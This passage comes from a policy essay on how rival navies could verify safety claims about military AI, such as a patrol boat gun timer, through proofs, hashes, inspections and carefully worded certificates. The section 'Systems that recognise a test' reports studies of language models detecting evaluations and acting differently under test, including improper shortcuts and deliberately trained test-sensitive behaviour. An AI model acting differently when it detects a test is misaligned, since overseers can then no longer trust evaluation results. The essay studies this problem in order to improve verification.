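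Developers can also prove statements about how they trained a model, which could support claims about the process they followed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token check on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters.

### Choosing between the two methods

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust because the rival needs to rely only on the mathematics and its own computer. It doesn't matter who made the owner's chips or who guards the building. But the software that makes and checks the proofs can still contain mistakes. According to Solberg, Anthropic had a computer verify the mathematics of FlashProve's method but only tested the programs that carry it out.

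However, the owner has to run the model to make the proof, so it sees the rival's tests. If it had to commit to its model before receiving them, it couldn't tune the model to pass. But the rival could use each test only once, and its jamming patterns would no longer be secret. Confidential computing can hide each side's files from the other.

The proofs also work on whole numbers, whereas AI models normally use rounded decimals. Sable therefore proves results for a converted model, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. If the owner proved that converted ship-recognition software made errors in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, the rival would still know nothing certain about the original, so the owner would have to put the converted version on its boats for the proof to apply to them.

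Confidential computing is much cheaper to run and further along. The hardware is on the market, and the method has been tested on a commercial model. But it relies on chips that a hostile state may have helped design or learned to break.

The patrol boat tests could use both a proof and a protected computer. A proof could show that the gun stopped within ten seconds in all 30,000 committed logs. If each log has 6,000 entries with ten values each, the proof would cover about 1.8 billion values, less than 1/300 of the number Sable handled for one long text, so computing time would hardly matter. The proof would not show that the logs were genuine. The protected computer could check that by rerunning the simulations, and could also try the jamming patterns that the rival wants to hide.

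### Whether the navies would still need an institution

The argument for doing without a trusted institution is that people are unreliable. UNSCOM's inspectors sent their recordings to three governments. A computer can delete its files, while an examiner will remember what they saw, and each side can check the computer's program for itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that competent states might be able to watch each other's tests well enough to need no higher authority, but it takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. The two governments might not even need a shared building if they used a zero-knowledge proof.

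But someone still has to approve the tests. In the British pilot, people spent nearly 27 of the 28 minutes agreeing on a small test between friendly organisations with nothing secret at stake. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a system can pass a technical rule without meeting the policy goal behind it. The navies cannot use a proof to determine whether 30,000 simulations represent a real confrontation, or whether a failure rate of 0.01 per cent is low enough.

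Someone also has to guard the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress, and they call for small computing clusters that rivals can secure together. They write about rules for thousands of AI chips, so guarding one room of simple processors should be easier, though it would still take staff whom both navies accept.

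Disputes are the hardest part to automate. If the computer twice returned "no verdict", each navy might accuse the other of loading a faulty file. They could send a joint team to investigate, but its members would probably side with their own countries, and each government would object to the other's engineers opening its files. A neutral engineer could inspect both files and report only which one was damaged.

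Given these objections, an institution still seems necessary, but it could be much less dangerous. Guards wouldn't have to open the files, and the engineers who approve the test program wouldn't have to see the logs. Only an assessor called in after a dispute would need to see the boat's secrets, and in most years there might be no dispute.

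## Linking the tested system to the one in the field

A protected computer could show that one copy of the patrol boat's software passed every test, even though the boats in the strait run different software. A true test result can mislead the rival if the owner submits a system it doesn't field, changes the system afterwards, or fields a system that behaves differently during testing.

### Checking that the boats run the tested software

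The simplest protection against substitution is a cryptographic commitment. The intermediary calculates a hash of the software it has tested and keeps the hash. Months later, an inspector hashes the software on a boat in service. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (CSET, 2021) proposes this method, which lets the inspector leave the naval base with a hash but no copy of the software.

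If a settings file holds only a few numbers, the rival could hash every plausible combination until one matched, so the owner should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Inspectors can't rely on the boat's own computer to calculate the hash, because the owner could program it to report the expected hash whatever software it is running. They would have to read the memory chips with separate equipment that both navies trust. Nevada's casino regulator checks slot machines in a similar way, by comparing a code calculated from a machine's chips with the code for the approved version. In the 1990s one of the regulator's own programmers reportedly used its test equipment to plant rigged software in the machines.

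Engineers from both navies could build a reader for the boat's timer that shows only whether the code matches. A large AI model is harder to check, because the owner will fear that the reader or a captured boat could reveal the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests loading the model in a facility that both sides watch. The device would encrypt the model with a key that only its own chip holds, and inspectors would record the hash of the encrypted copy. They could check that hash later, perhaps even on wreckage, without reading the model. Nobody is known to have built such hardware, and the paper's optimistic estimate is that it would take several years of focused work.

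The inspectors also have to choose the boats themselves. Suppose the owner has 40 boats and has put different software on four of them. Inspectors who check ten at random have a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and they must check 21 to raise this to 95 per cent. The owner must not have time to reinstall the tested software once it knows which boats the inspectors have chosen. Inspectors could seal a boat in port within minutes of choosing it, but a boat at sea might take days to return. They would also need a complete list of the boats, which the owner may regard as secret.

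### Inspecting the weapon

A matching hash doesn't rule out a second computer elsewhere on the boat that can also power the gun. Inspectors have to look at the hardware to find one. Mittelsteadt argues that they don't need to see all of it, because a military drone consists of subsystems such as navigation, communications and weapon release. The owner would open only the relevant subsystems, called "verification zones", and keep the others closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI.

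To check that a drone can't use force without a human decision, inspectors would open the weapon-release subsystem and trace where its commands come from. They can verify the claim if commands arrive only through open zones that lead back to a human, but not if any can come from a closed zone. The fuel system would stay closed. A "checkpoint" between zones could, for instance, accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire.

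The patrol boat's timer already works much like a checkpoint, so inspectors could trace the gun's power supply and confirm that no route bypasses the timer. Few weapons would be this easy to inspect. Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons' subsystems are often too interconnected to separate, that checkpoints may slow a system down, and that opening code to inspectors makes it easier to attack.

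A cruder inspection method would be to look for specialised AI chips. If the weapon-release subsystem has none and has no connection to the rest of the drone, AI probably doesn't control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest programs a small drone needs. The method also wouldn't help with the boat, whose owner openly uses AI to aim the gun.

Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that would stay on the weapon between inspections. Computers give off faint electromagnetic emissions, known as Van Eck radiation, as they run. The sensor would learn the normal pattern and alert inspectors if it changed. Research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar method to detect malware more than 99 per cent of the time. However, a cheating owner, unlike someone who installs a malware detector, would try to shield or deceive the sensor. Ageing circuits and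 nearby radar jammers could also cause false alarms. The owner also has reason to object, because the same emissions can reveal the code.

He also suggests giving inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still runs but that nobody can understand. DARPA estimated that the best scrambling methods then available took about a day to crack, so a hash is safer.

### What a change does to the verdict

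An update could replace the tested software on every boat a day after the inspection. The update would change the hash, so the intermediary could tell that the verdict applies to an older version, but not whether the difference matters. A new map display is probably harmless, but a fix that helps the radio hold on to weak signals could keep the gun powered for longer.

New data can change the system's behaviour while the program stays the same. If the navy retrains its ship-recognition model on last winter's recordings, the model's weights change and its old error rate no longer applies. A revised list of ship signatures could also change what the boat treats as a target, so the commitment must cover data files as well as programs. The error rate can also rise when no file has changed, for example if the rival buys ferries of a type missing from the model's training data.

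New rules of engagement do not change the software, because they are orders to people. In the earlier example of a crisis with 100 link losses a week, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent meant one runaway boat about every ten weeks. If new orders let crews fire much more readily and link losses during firing rise to 1,000 a week, the rival would face about one runaway boat a week, ten times as many as before, even though the certificate would still be accurate.

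Existing rules differ on which changes require a new test. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after any change, to confirm that critical safety features still work. The US medical device regulator lets manufacturers describe planned changes to an AI product in advance, along with the tests for each, and then make the changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and the original assessment covered. The American medical rule would suit a navy that updates often, but two rivals could not let the owner decide whether an update stays within the plan.

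A full retest after every update would be very demanding. Suppose the navy updates the boat monthly, and each verdict needs 2,995 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 23 trials a day per boat, one boat would take 130 days. Five boats would take 26 days, so the verdict would be current for only about four days before the next update. To finish in three days, the navy would need 44 boats. Twelve retests a year would require 35,940 trials.

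The owner would also probably fail a series at some point, even if its boats were ten times better than the claim requires. A boat that good, failing in only 0.01 per cent of link losses, has a 74 per cent chance of completing one series without a failure, but only about a 3 per cent chance of completing twelve in a row.

The navies could make this manageable by freezing the timer's design and software. Monthly updates to the rest of the boat would require a hash check on the timer and a short series of trials to confirm that nothing interferes with it. Only a change to the timer, the radio receiver or the wiring between them would require the full series. Testers could run much of that series on a workbench, where 2,995 trials at 30 seconds each would take about 25 hours. However, the freeze would prevent the owner from quickly repairing a fault in the timer, so the agreement would need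 to permit urgent repairs, with the certificate lapsing until the tests were complete.

Frequent updates to ship-recognition software need another approach. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on real conversations that users had with an earlier one. A navy could similarly run each new version on recordings from past patrols. This would take few resources and be more realistic than testing on invented cases, but it would miss situations that only the new version would have steered the boat into.

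### Systems that recognise a test

Research in 2026 repeatedly found that language models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models records of conversations and programming sessions and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Given one record of each kind, a model would have picked out the evaluation between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones at this within a few months, so the problem affects both sides of the main military rivalry.

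Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. Models suspect tests unprompted at varying rates. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots. Their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 6 per cent of the hazardous tasks they carried out step by step, and in 19 per cent of those that needed a single response. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations.

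The effect on behaviour is less clear. One model in *SayDo* acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspecting a test could have made the model act more safely, or the most obviously dangerous tasks could also have looked most like tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that comes closer to showing a cause. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the model took an improper shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent. The rate for the previous version barely changed.

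But tests can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effects also differed in size and direction between models.

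An intermediary testing a language model that advises commanders therefore can't assume that the test gives a safe upper limit on the model's failure rate. It may have to withhold a verdict, as one outside evaluator did when a model appeared to recognise its tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew the correct result because they had trained the model to behave differently when tested. An intermediary would not know the correct result, and to make such adjustments it would need access to the owner's weights, perhaps inside a protected computer.

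The boat's timer only counts the seconds since the last valid signal, so it can't detect a test on its own, but its owner could program it to do so. Volkswagen did this with about 11 million diesel cars. Their software used clues such as steering movements to detect a laboratory emissions test, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

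Inspectors are more likely to detect a system that behaves differently during tests if it is a timer than if it is a language model. They can read a timer's short program and question any condition whose only purpose is to identify a test. They can also load the gun with blanks and cut the link without warning during an ordinary patrol. In a language model, the tendency may arise from training without anyone intending it, and reading the weights won't reveal it. Ship-recognition software falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't reason about its situation, but an owner could train it to respond to a hidden mark in the test images, so the intermediary should take its own recordings.

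### Whether AI offers anything to measure

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI lacks the physical signals that nuclear inspectors rely on. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, and think that methods for interpreting what happens inside a neural network are too immature to convince experts in general.

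The comparison isn't quite fair, because the neutron count could only identify the missile, not show whether a crew might launch it by mistake. Software is arguably easier to identify, since a hash distinguishes two files more clearly than a neutron count distinguishes two missiles. Inspectors may not be able to reach the memory chips, but missile inspectors had to negotiate access too.

Some safety claims are about physical events, which are easier to check than behaviour is to predict. An engineer from either navy can connect a meter to the gun's firing circuit, cut the radio link and see when the voltage drops. No instrument can measure whether a language model will recommend a strike in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed. The argument is therefore strong for the language models in command roles that most concern Fujimoto and Benz, and much weaker for a weapon with a simple hardware safeguard.

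### Checking the records after an attack

If inspectors can't establish in advance how a weapon will behave, they could check what it did. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such a scheme for a treaty that would require a human decision behind every attack. It would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
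2. When the operator orders an attack, a recorder with a published design, called a "glass box", calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body collect the codes at regular visits, while the state keeps the records.
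5. If evidence suggests that a weapon attacked without a human decision, the treaty body asks for the record of that attack and checks it against the hash.

If a weapon fired before the console issued the command, the command can't have caused it to fire. The state also can't edit the record afterwards without changing the hash.

Altmann restated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible: Checking Compliance With an Autonomous Weapon Ban* (2024). He considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack autonomously, because its owner could load different software soon after any inspection. In his version, the treaty body would open records several months after an attack, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. It would choose some at random and others on suspicion, for instance when a swarm seemed to need more operators than the owner could plausibly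 have. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would first send its data to the control station. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks. He adds that before any treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic.

That would suit the two navies. After a shooting in the strait, the owner could open the record to the intermediary, which would compare the time of the last valid signal with the time of the last round. A boat that has lost its link can't receive a code from the console, so the scheme would need some changes. Each glass box would have to work alone, and the boxes' clocks would have to stay synchronized even under jamming. Real link losses during firing would be too rare to establish a failure rate, though a single record could show a breach of the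 promise.

A hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it. The owner could stage the video, feed the recorder false data or use an unregistered weapon. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave an order, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically. The boat may also sink with its records. The rival's more basic objection is that the check comes after the damage, so it may discourage a deliberate violation but can't prevent a malfunction.

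The owner can also object that stolen codes would reveal when and how often the weapons had fired. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only gibberish, but each code comes with a time. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests combining many commitments into one and sending it on a fixed schedule. The software would hash the codes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one code remained for the day. This daily code would look the same whether the boats had fired once or a thousand times. The owner could later prove that any one of 1,000 records was included by revealing about ten of the intermediate codes.

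### Why Oxford researchers rate weapons agreements so low

The Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance* considers these methods but, as mentioned earlier, still rates the verifiability of weapons agreements as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of effort. One reason is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary find a countermeasure. Inspectors might be able to show that an AI can't fire the weapon, or that a device has too little computing power for full autonomy, but states may not allow the inspection.

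Proving that a weapon runs the approved model depends on hardware that nobody has built. Permanently locking one model into each device would prevent updates from changing the approved model, but few armed forces would accept a weapon they could not update.

Records of use don't require speculative hardware, but according to the paper, a weapon on patrol for months or years might be unable to store everything. If the military keeps the data centrally instead, inspectors have to check that it came from the weapon. Ideally a computer would examine the records without showing them to anyone, but the laws of war are hard to turn into rules that software can apply. Human examiners would learn about the military's operations, staff and equipment, perhaps more than it would tolerate even years later.

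The rating is a judgement based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The paper also focuses more on scalable technical methods than on people and institutions, so it doesn't directly estimate what a neutral intermediary could achieve. Freezing the timer avoids the update problem, and testing it with a stopwatch avoids having to interpret the laws of war. But the owner would still have to let someone open the boat, and its navy could reasonably worry about what else that person would see.

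## What the certificate says and what a rival can infer from it

Once the trials are over and inspectors have matched the software on the boats to the tested version, the intermediary has to tell the rival the result. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says verification would ideally reveal only whether a state is complying, but even a bare pass confirms that jamming can stop the gun from firing. Careful wording can still keep the rest of the test file from the rival and make it harder for either government to read too much into a pass.

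### A good certificate and a bad one

A usable text could fit in 75 words:

> For the boats listed in Annex A, in peacetime patrol mode, the gun stops firing within ten seconds of losing its operator link. Trials under the conditions in Annex B support a failure rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This finding covers no other weapon, setting or behaviour. It expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the timer, radio receiver or their wiring changes. This certificate is issued only to the two governments.

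Annex A would define a lost link and give the hash of the tested software. Annex B would name the kinds of conditions, such as rain, rough water and jamming, but would not give frequencies or signal strengths.

A careless intermediary might write this instead:

> The patrol boat is safe. The gun stopped in all 299 trials, after 6.2 seconds on average and 9.7 seconds when testers sent short bursts on the receiver's backup frequency. Testers also noticed that the camera loses small craft approaching from astern at dusk.

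No trial could support the first sentence. A saboteur can learn from the second which interference keeps the gun firing longest, and the third reveals a blind spot unrelated to the claim. The text also omits the software version and expiry date, so the owner could still quote it years later.

Even a discreet list of conditions can reveal a weakness by what it omits. If Annex B covers rain and rough water but not fog, the rival will suspect that the boat fails in fog. The two navies should therefore write one list for both sides' boats before any testing starts. If a boat can't pass under all the listed conditions, the intermediary should refuse the certificate rather than remove conditions from the list.

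For a language model, the conditions have to include the instructions it received. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that played a search game and sometimes ended it with a false verdict. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how to complete the game, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. By the formula used for the boat's trials, none in 58 supports only a rate below about 5 per cent, so the certificate needs a confidence level as well as a result.

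The expiry date should be fixed and known to both sides. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025) models information passing from an expert to a decision-maker through other people. In that model, when review dates are publicly known, skipping another review is eventually no longer worthwhile. If the boat's certificate lapses every six months on a known date, the owner can't pass off a missing renewal as slow paperwork. Some changes end the certificate sooner, under the retesting rules described earlier.

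The same paper finds that the full truth can reach the recipient when everyone in the chain is biased in the same direction, but not when someone is biased in the opposite direction. The intermediary should therefore send the certificate directly to both governments at the same time, rather than through the owner's foreign ministry.

### Pass or fail, or a grade

A rival would learn more from a measured failure rate than from a pass. But a system's owner can refuse to take part, and is more likely to do so if a published score would reveal that the system barely passed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier who wants to inform the public as fully as possible may do better by withholding exact scores, because more applicants then come forward.

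Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each owner knows its own score, and that applying is as bad for an owner as a 40-point drop in outsiders' estimate of its quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only owners with 80 or more apply. Outsiders credit owners that stay away with 40, the average of everyone below 80, so an owner with exactly 80 gains 40 points by applying, which just offsets the burden. If the certifier instead publishes only whether an owner scored above 50, outsiders credit those who pass with 75 and everyone else with 25. The 50-point difference outweighs the burden, so everyone above 50 applies. Outsiders' average squared error is about half what it is with exact scores, even though they see no scores.

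Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries and found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five comparable mandatory labels gave detailed grades. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) reach a similar result for sellers who don't initially know their own quality. They point out that the coarse Energy Star label covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which uses a much finer scale. Dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

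A certifier's own interests can affect how much it reveals. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which would worry a state whose weapon is being certified. When sellers choose the test instead, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner acting for society could improve matters by raising the standard.

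In these models, a buyer doesn't use what it learns to attack the seller, but a rival state might. This strengthens the case for a pass-or-fail certificate, because the secrecy lost by disclosing an exact score would hurt a navy more than a manufacturer. For the same reason, the two governments should set the pass mark themselves rather than leave it to the owner or the intermediary.

### What to report after a failure

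The intermediary could report a failure openly or issue no certificate. The owner would prefer no certificate, because the rival couldn't then tell a boat that failed from one that nobody submitted. But the rival would lose reports of failure, which are the verdicts it has most reason to believe.

One compromise is to tell the owner first and allow 60 days for repairs and a single retest. If the boat fails again, or the owner declines the retest, both governments receive a notice that the intermediary has not established the claim. Allowing only one retest matters because each extra attempt gives an unsafe boat another chance to pass. If an unsafe boat passes 20 per cent of the time and the owner changes nothing between attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 36 per cent in two attempts and 49 per cent in three. A certificate issued after a retest should therefore mention the retest,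 even though this reveals that the boat failed once.

How much a reported failure hurts the owner depends on which claim failed. A rival that learns the boat's gun doesn't always stop firing gains little it can use in battle, and may keep its distance. But if it learns that the owner's ship-recognition software can mistake civilian vessels for warships, it can infer that cheap decoys might draw the owner's fire.

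### How harmless answers add up

Suppose the rival already knows that the boat's failure rate is below 10.24 per cent, and may ask whether the rate is below any threshold the rival chooses. It first asks about 5.12 per cent. If the answer is yes, it asks about 2.56, and if no, about 7.68, halving the range each time. Ten answers place the rate in one of 1,024 intervals, each 0.01 of a percentage point wide. The rival can therefore use pass-or-fail answers to learn almost exactly the failure rate that the certificate withheld.

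The damage comes from letting the rival choose each question after hearing the last answer. For n questions,

intervals the rival can distinguish = 2ⁿ if it chooses as it goes, but only n + 1 if both sides fix the thresholds beforehand

Ten fixed thresholds give 11 intervals. If the intermediary judges the failure rate from 299 trials, the number of failures can take only 300 values, so the rival can identify it with nine well-chosen questions.

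Statisticians who protect census and medical records know this problem well. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives the example of asking how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover large groups, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. A rival could similarly ask whether the boat passes under all the agreed conditions, then whether it passes when the intermediary leaves out the jamming trials. If the first answer is no and the second is yes, the rival learns that the boat fails under jamming and can use a jammer against it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the correct answers themselves reveal the weakness.

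The intermediary also can't safely refuse only the dangerous questions because, as Dwork points out, a refusal can itself reveal something. Adding random errors to the answers works better, but if the intermediary draws a fresh error each time, the rival can repeat a question and average the errors out. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), the errors have to grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so 100 answers need errors about ten times as large as one answer does. The errors can stay the same size if the number of answers is fixed.

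The US Census Bureau found in internal tests that attackers could reconstruct records from its published 2010 statistics, which compromised the privacy of 46 per cent of the population, according to *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023). Dwork (2011) gives the general rule that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy."

Adding random errors works for population statistics, where a count that is off by 50 does little harm. In a certificate, it would occasionally produce a false pass, which no rival would accept. Limiting the number of answers is better. The two sides could agree on one question and threshold per safety claim before testing starts, and allow one verdict for each version of the system. They should also keep a running total of answers from every intermediary over the years, since the rival can combine old certificates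 with new ones.

The rival can also combine a certificate with facts from elsewhere. In an example from Dwork, someone who knows only that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from a database of average heights, even if he isn't in it. Similarly, if the owner has exported a boat with a similar timer, a rival that has examined that boat could learn more from the certificate than the intermediary would expect. Only the owner knows enough to check for this, so its security service should review each question before the owner agrees to it.

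Fixed questions have a drawback, which Glaser and colleagues noticed in nuclear inspections. Once the two sides set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. If the patrol boat's trials always end 30 seconds after the link fails, its owner could program the gun to resume firing after 40 seconds. The sides should therefore fix the question and its threshold but let the intermediary vary the trials and keep them secret.

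### How far a pass should change the rival's mind

"95 per cent confidence" means that a boat with a 1 per cent failure rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The rival could easily misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true, but that chance also depends on what the rival believed beforehand and on how often an unsafe boat passes for any reason.

Suppose the rival starts out 70 per cent sure that the claim is true, and that a safe boat passes 95 per cent of the time. Let f be the chance that an unsafe boat passes. After a pass,

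probability that the claim is true = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × f)

If f is 20 per cent, the rival should now be about 92 per cent sure. If f is 60 per cent, it should be only about 79 per cent sure, so the pass has hardly changed its confidence. The table shows the results for rivals whose initial trust is higher or lower.

| Belief before the test | After a pass, f = 20% | After a pass, f = 60% | After a failure, f = 20% | After a failure, f = 60% |
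|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| 70% | 92% | 79% | 13% | 23% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% | 36% | 53% |

A sceptical rival needs a good test far more than a trusting rival does. A rival that initially gave the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true would still think it more likely false than true after a pass on a weak test.

Luck accounts for only a small part of f. If unsafe boats pass 5 per cent of the time by luck, f reaches 20 per cent when about 16 per cent of them have faults the trials can't detect, and 60 per cent when about 58 per cent do. Substituted software and behaviour that changes under test would raise it further. The rival can reasonably assume a low f for the boat's simple timer, but not for a language model that advises commanders, because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, physical measurements are lacking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify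 International Agreements About AI Development*, consider countries that evaluate each other's models. They warn that even with the right model and a secure test, evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

A rival that is unsure of f can average its guesses. If it thinks 20 and 60 per cent are equally likely, it should use 40 per cent, and a pass then raises its confidence from 70 to about 85 per cent.

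A safe boat also needs a very low true failure rate, about 0.017 per cent or one in 5,800, to have a 95 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

### What silence implies

A rival will also draw conclusions when it receives no certificate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can withhold information. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

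Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and gives two conditions for it. The sender must lose nothing by communicating, and the person deciding must be able to detect that someone is withholding information. With weapons, both conditions may fail, because certification exposes secrets and the rival may not know whether the owner has ever tested the boat. An owner with a good boat might therefore stay silent, so the rival could not conclude from silence that a boat is bad.

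To see how much cover, suppose that every owner of an unsafe boat stays silent, and that a fraction h of owners of safe boats do the same to protect their secrets. A rival that was 70 per cent sure of the boat should now put the chance that it is safe at

0.70h / (0.70h + 0.30)

If h is zero, there is no chance that a silent owner's boat is safe, as in Grossman's example. The chance is 19 per cent if h is 10 per cent, 54 per cent if h is 50 per cent, and 68 per cent if h is 90 per cent. In that last case, silence is almost no evidence that the boat is unsafe.

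The rival doesn't know h, because only the owner knows what certification would cost it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a general model around this kind of private cost. Someone with information worth x discloses it when

x − c ≥ P

where c is the cost of disclosure and P is the value that others assign to silence. They tested the model on company managers' earnings forecasts, which included many negative surprises. A model in which every company faces the same known cost would rule these out, so the data support costs that vary and stay private. Company forecasts are a long way from weapons, but secrecy costs probably vary even more between navies.

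Bertomeu and colleagues also show that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. If very bad outcomes are common enough, others judge silence so harshly that disclosing is still the better choice. A rival could similarly make certification the better choice by putting its fleet on alert around every uncertified boat, but this would carry some risk of starting the clash it feared.

An intermediary that protects secrets well lowers c, so more owners of safe boats apply and silence becomes stronger evidence of a weakness. This helps the rival but endangers an owner with a real weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI system that knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. The AI discloses strength because that deters any attack. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, and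 on average the defender does worse than if the AI had not existed. An AI that could commit in advance to revealing nothing useful would avoid this loss.

The two navies could adapt that remedy by deciding which classes of boat to submit, and when, before either knows how its boats will perform. A class outside the schedule would then arouse no suspicion.

### When a pass does harm

A certificate can lead the rival to take risks that it shouldn't. Imagine that one of its captains comes under fire from a patrol boat that has lost its link. If the claim is true, waiting ten seconds avoids a battle, and if it is false, waiting may cost lives. Suppose that being wrong to wait is five times as bad as being wrong to shoot back. Then waiting is the better choice only if the captain is more than

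5 / (5 + 1) = 83 per cent

sure of the claim. A pass from the better test, at 92 per cent, justifies waiting, while a pass from the weaker test, at 79 per cent, doesn't. A captain who mistakes the weaker test for the better one will wait when shooting back was the safer choice.

By the same arithmetic, a more credible certificate is more useful to both the captain and a raider, so it can encourage an attack. A raider who wants to jam the boat and board it gains if the gun falls silent and loses if it doesn't. If the loss would be five times the gain, the raid is worthwhile when the probability that the gun falls silent is above the same 83 per cent. At 70 per cent a careful raider would stay away, but after a pass on the better test it would attack.

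The owner can discourage the raider without weakening the promise. If a crewed ship patrols nearby and can fire on anyone who boards, the raider stands to lose more. Once the loss is 20 times the gain, the raider must be more than 95 per cent certain for a raid to be worthwhile, and the certificate doesn't provide that certainty. The captain's calculation stays the same. The sample certificate allows this arrangement because it covers no other weapon.

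Both governments could also use the certificate for propaganda. The owner could advertise the boat to foreign buyers as "internationally certified safe", or cite the certificate in a United Nations debate to argue that autonomous weapons need no new rules. The rival could present a lapsed certificate as proof that the boat is dangerous, even if the owner had only replaced a radio. Keeping the text confidential limits such claims and prevents outsiders from learning that jamming stops the gun from firing. However, it also allows either government to misquote the certificate without anyone else being able to check.

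The two navies should therefore give their intermediary more freedom to reply than the Swiss laboratory had in the Salisbury case. If either government described the certificate in public, the intermediary could say whether the description was accurate. If the government kept misquoting the certificate, the intermediary could publish all 75 words of it.

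## Whether rivals would accept an intermediary, and how they might begin

The two governments would have to agree to all these rules before the first trial. Large military powers have seldom let an outsider judge their weapons. Some experts think rivals would do better to inspect each other or rely on public promises and their own intelligence.

### Sending their own inspectors

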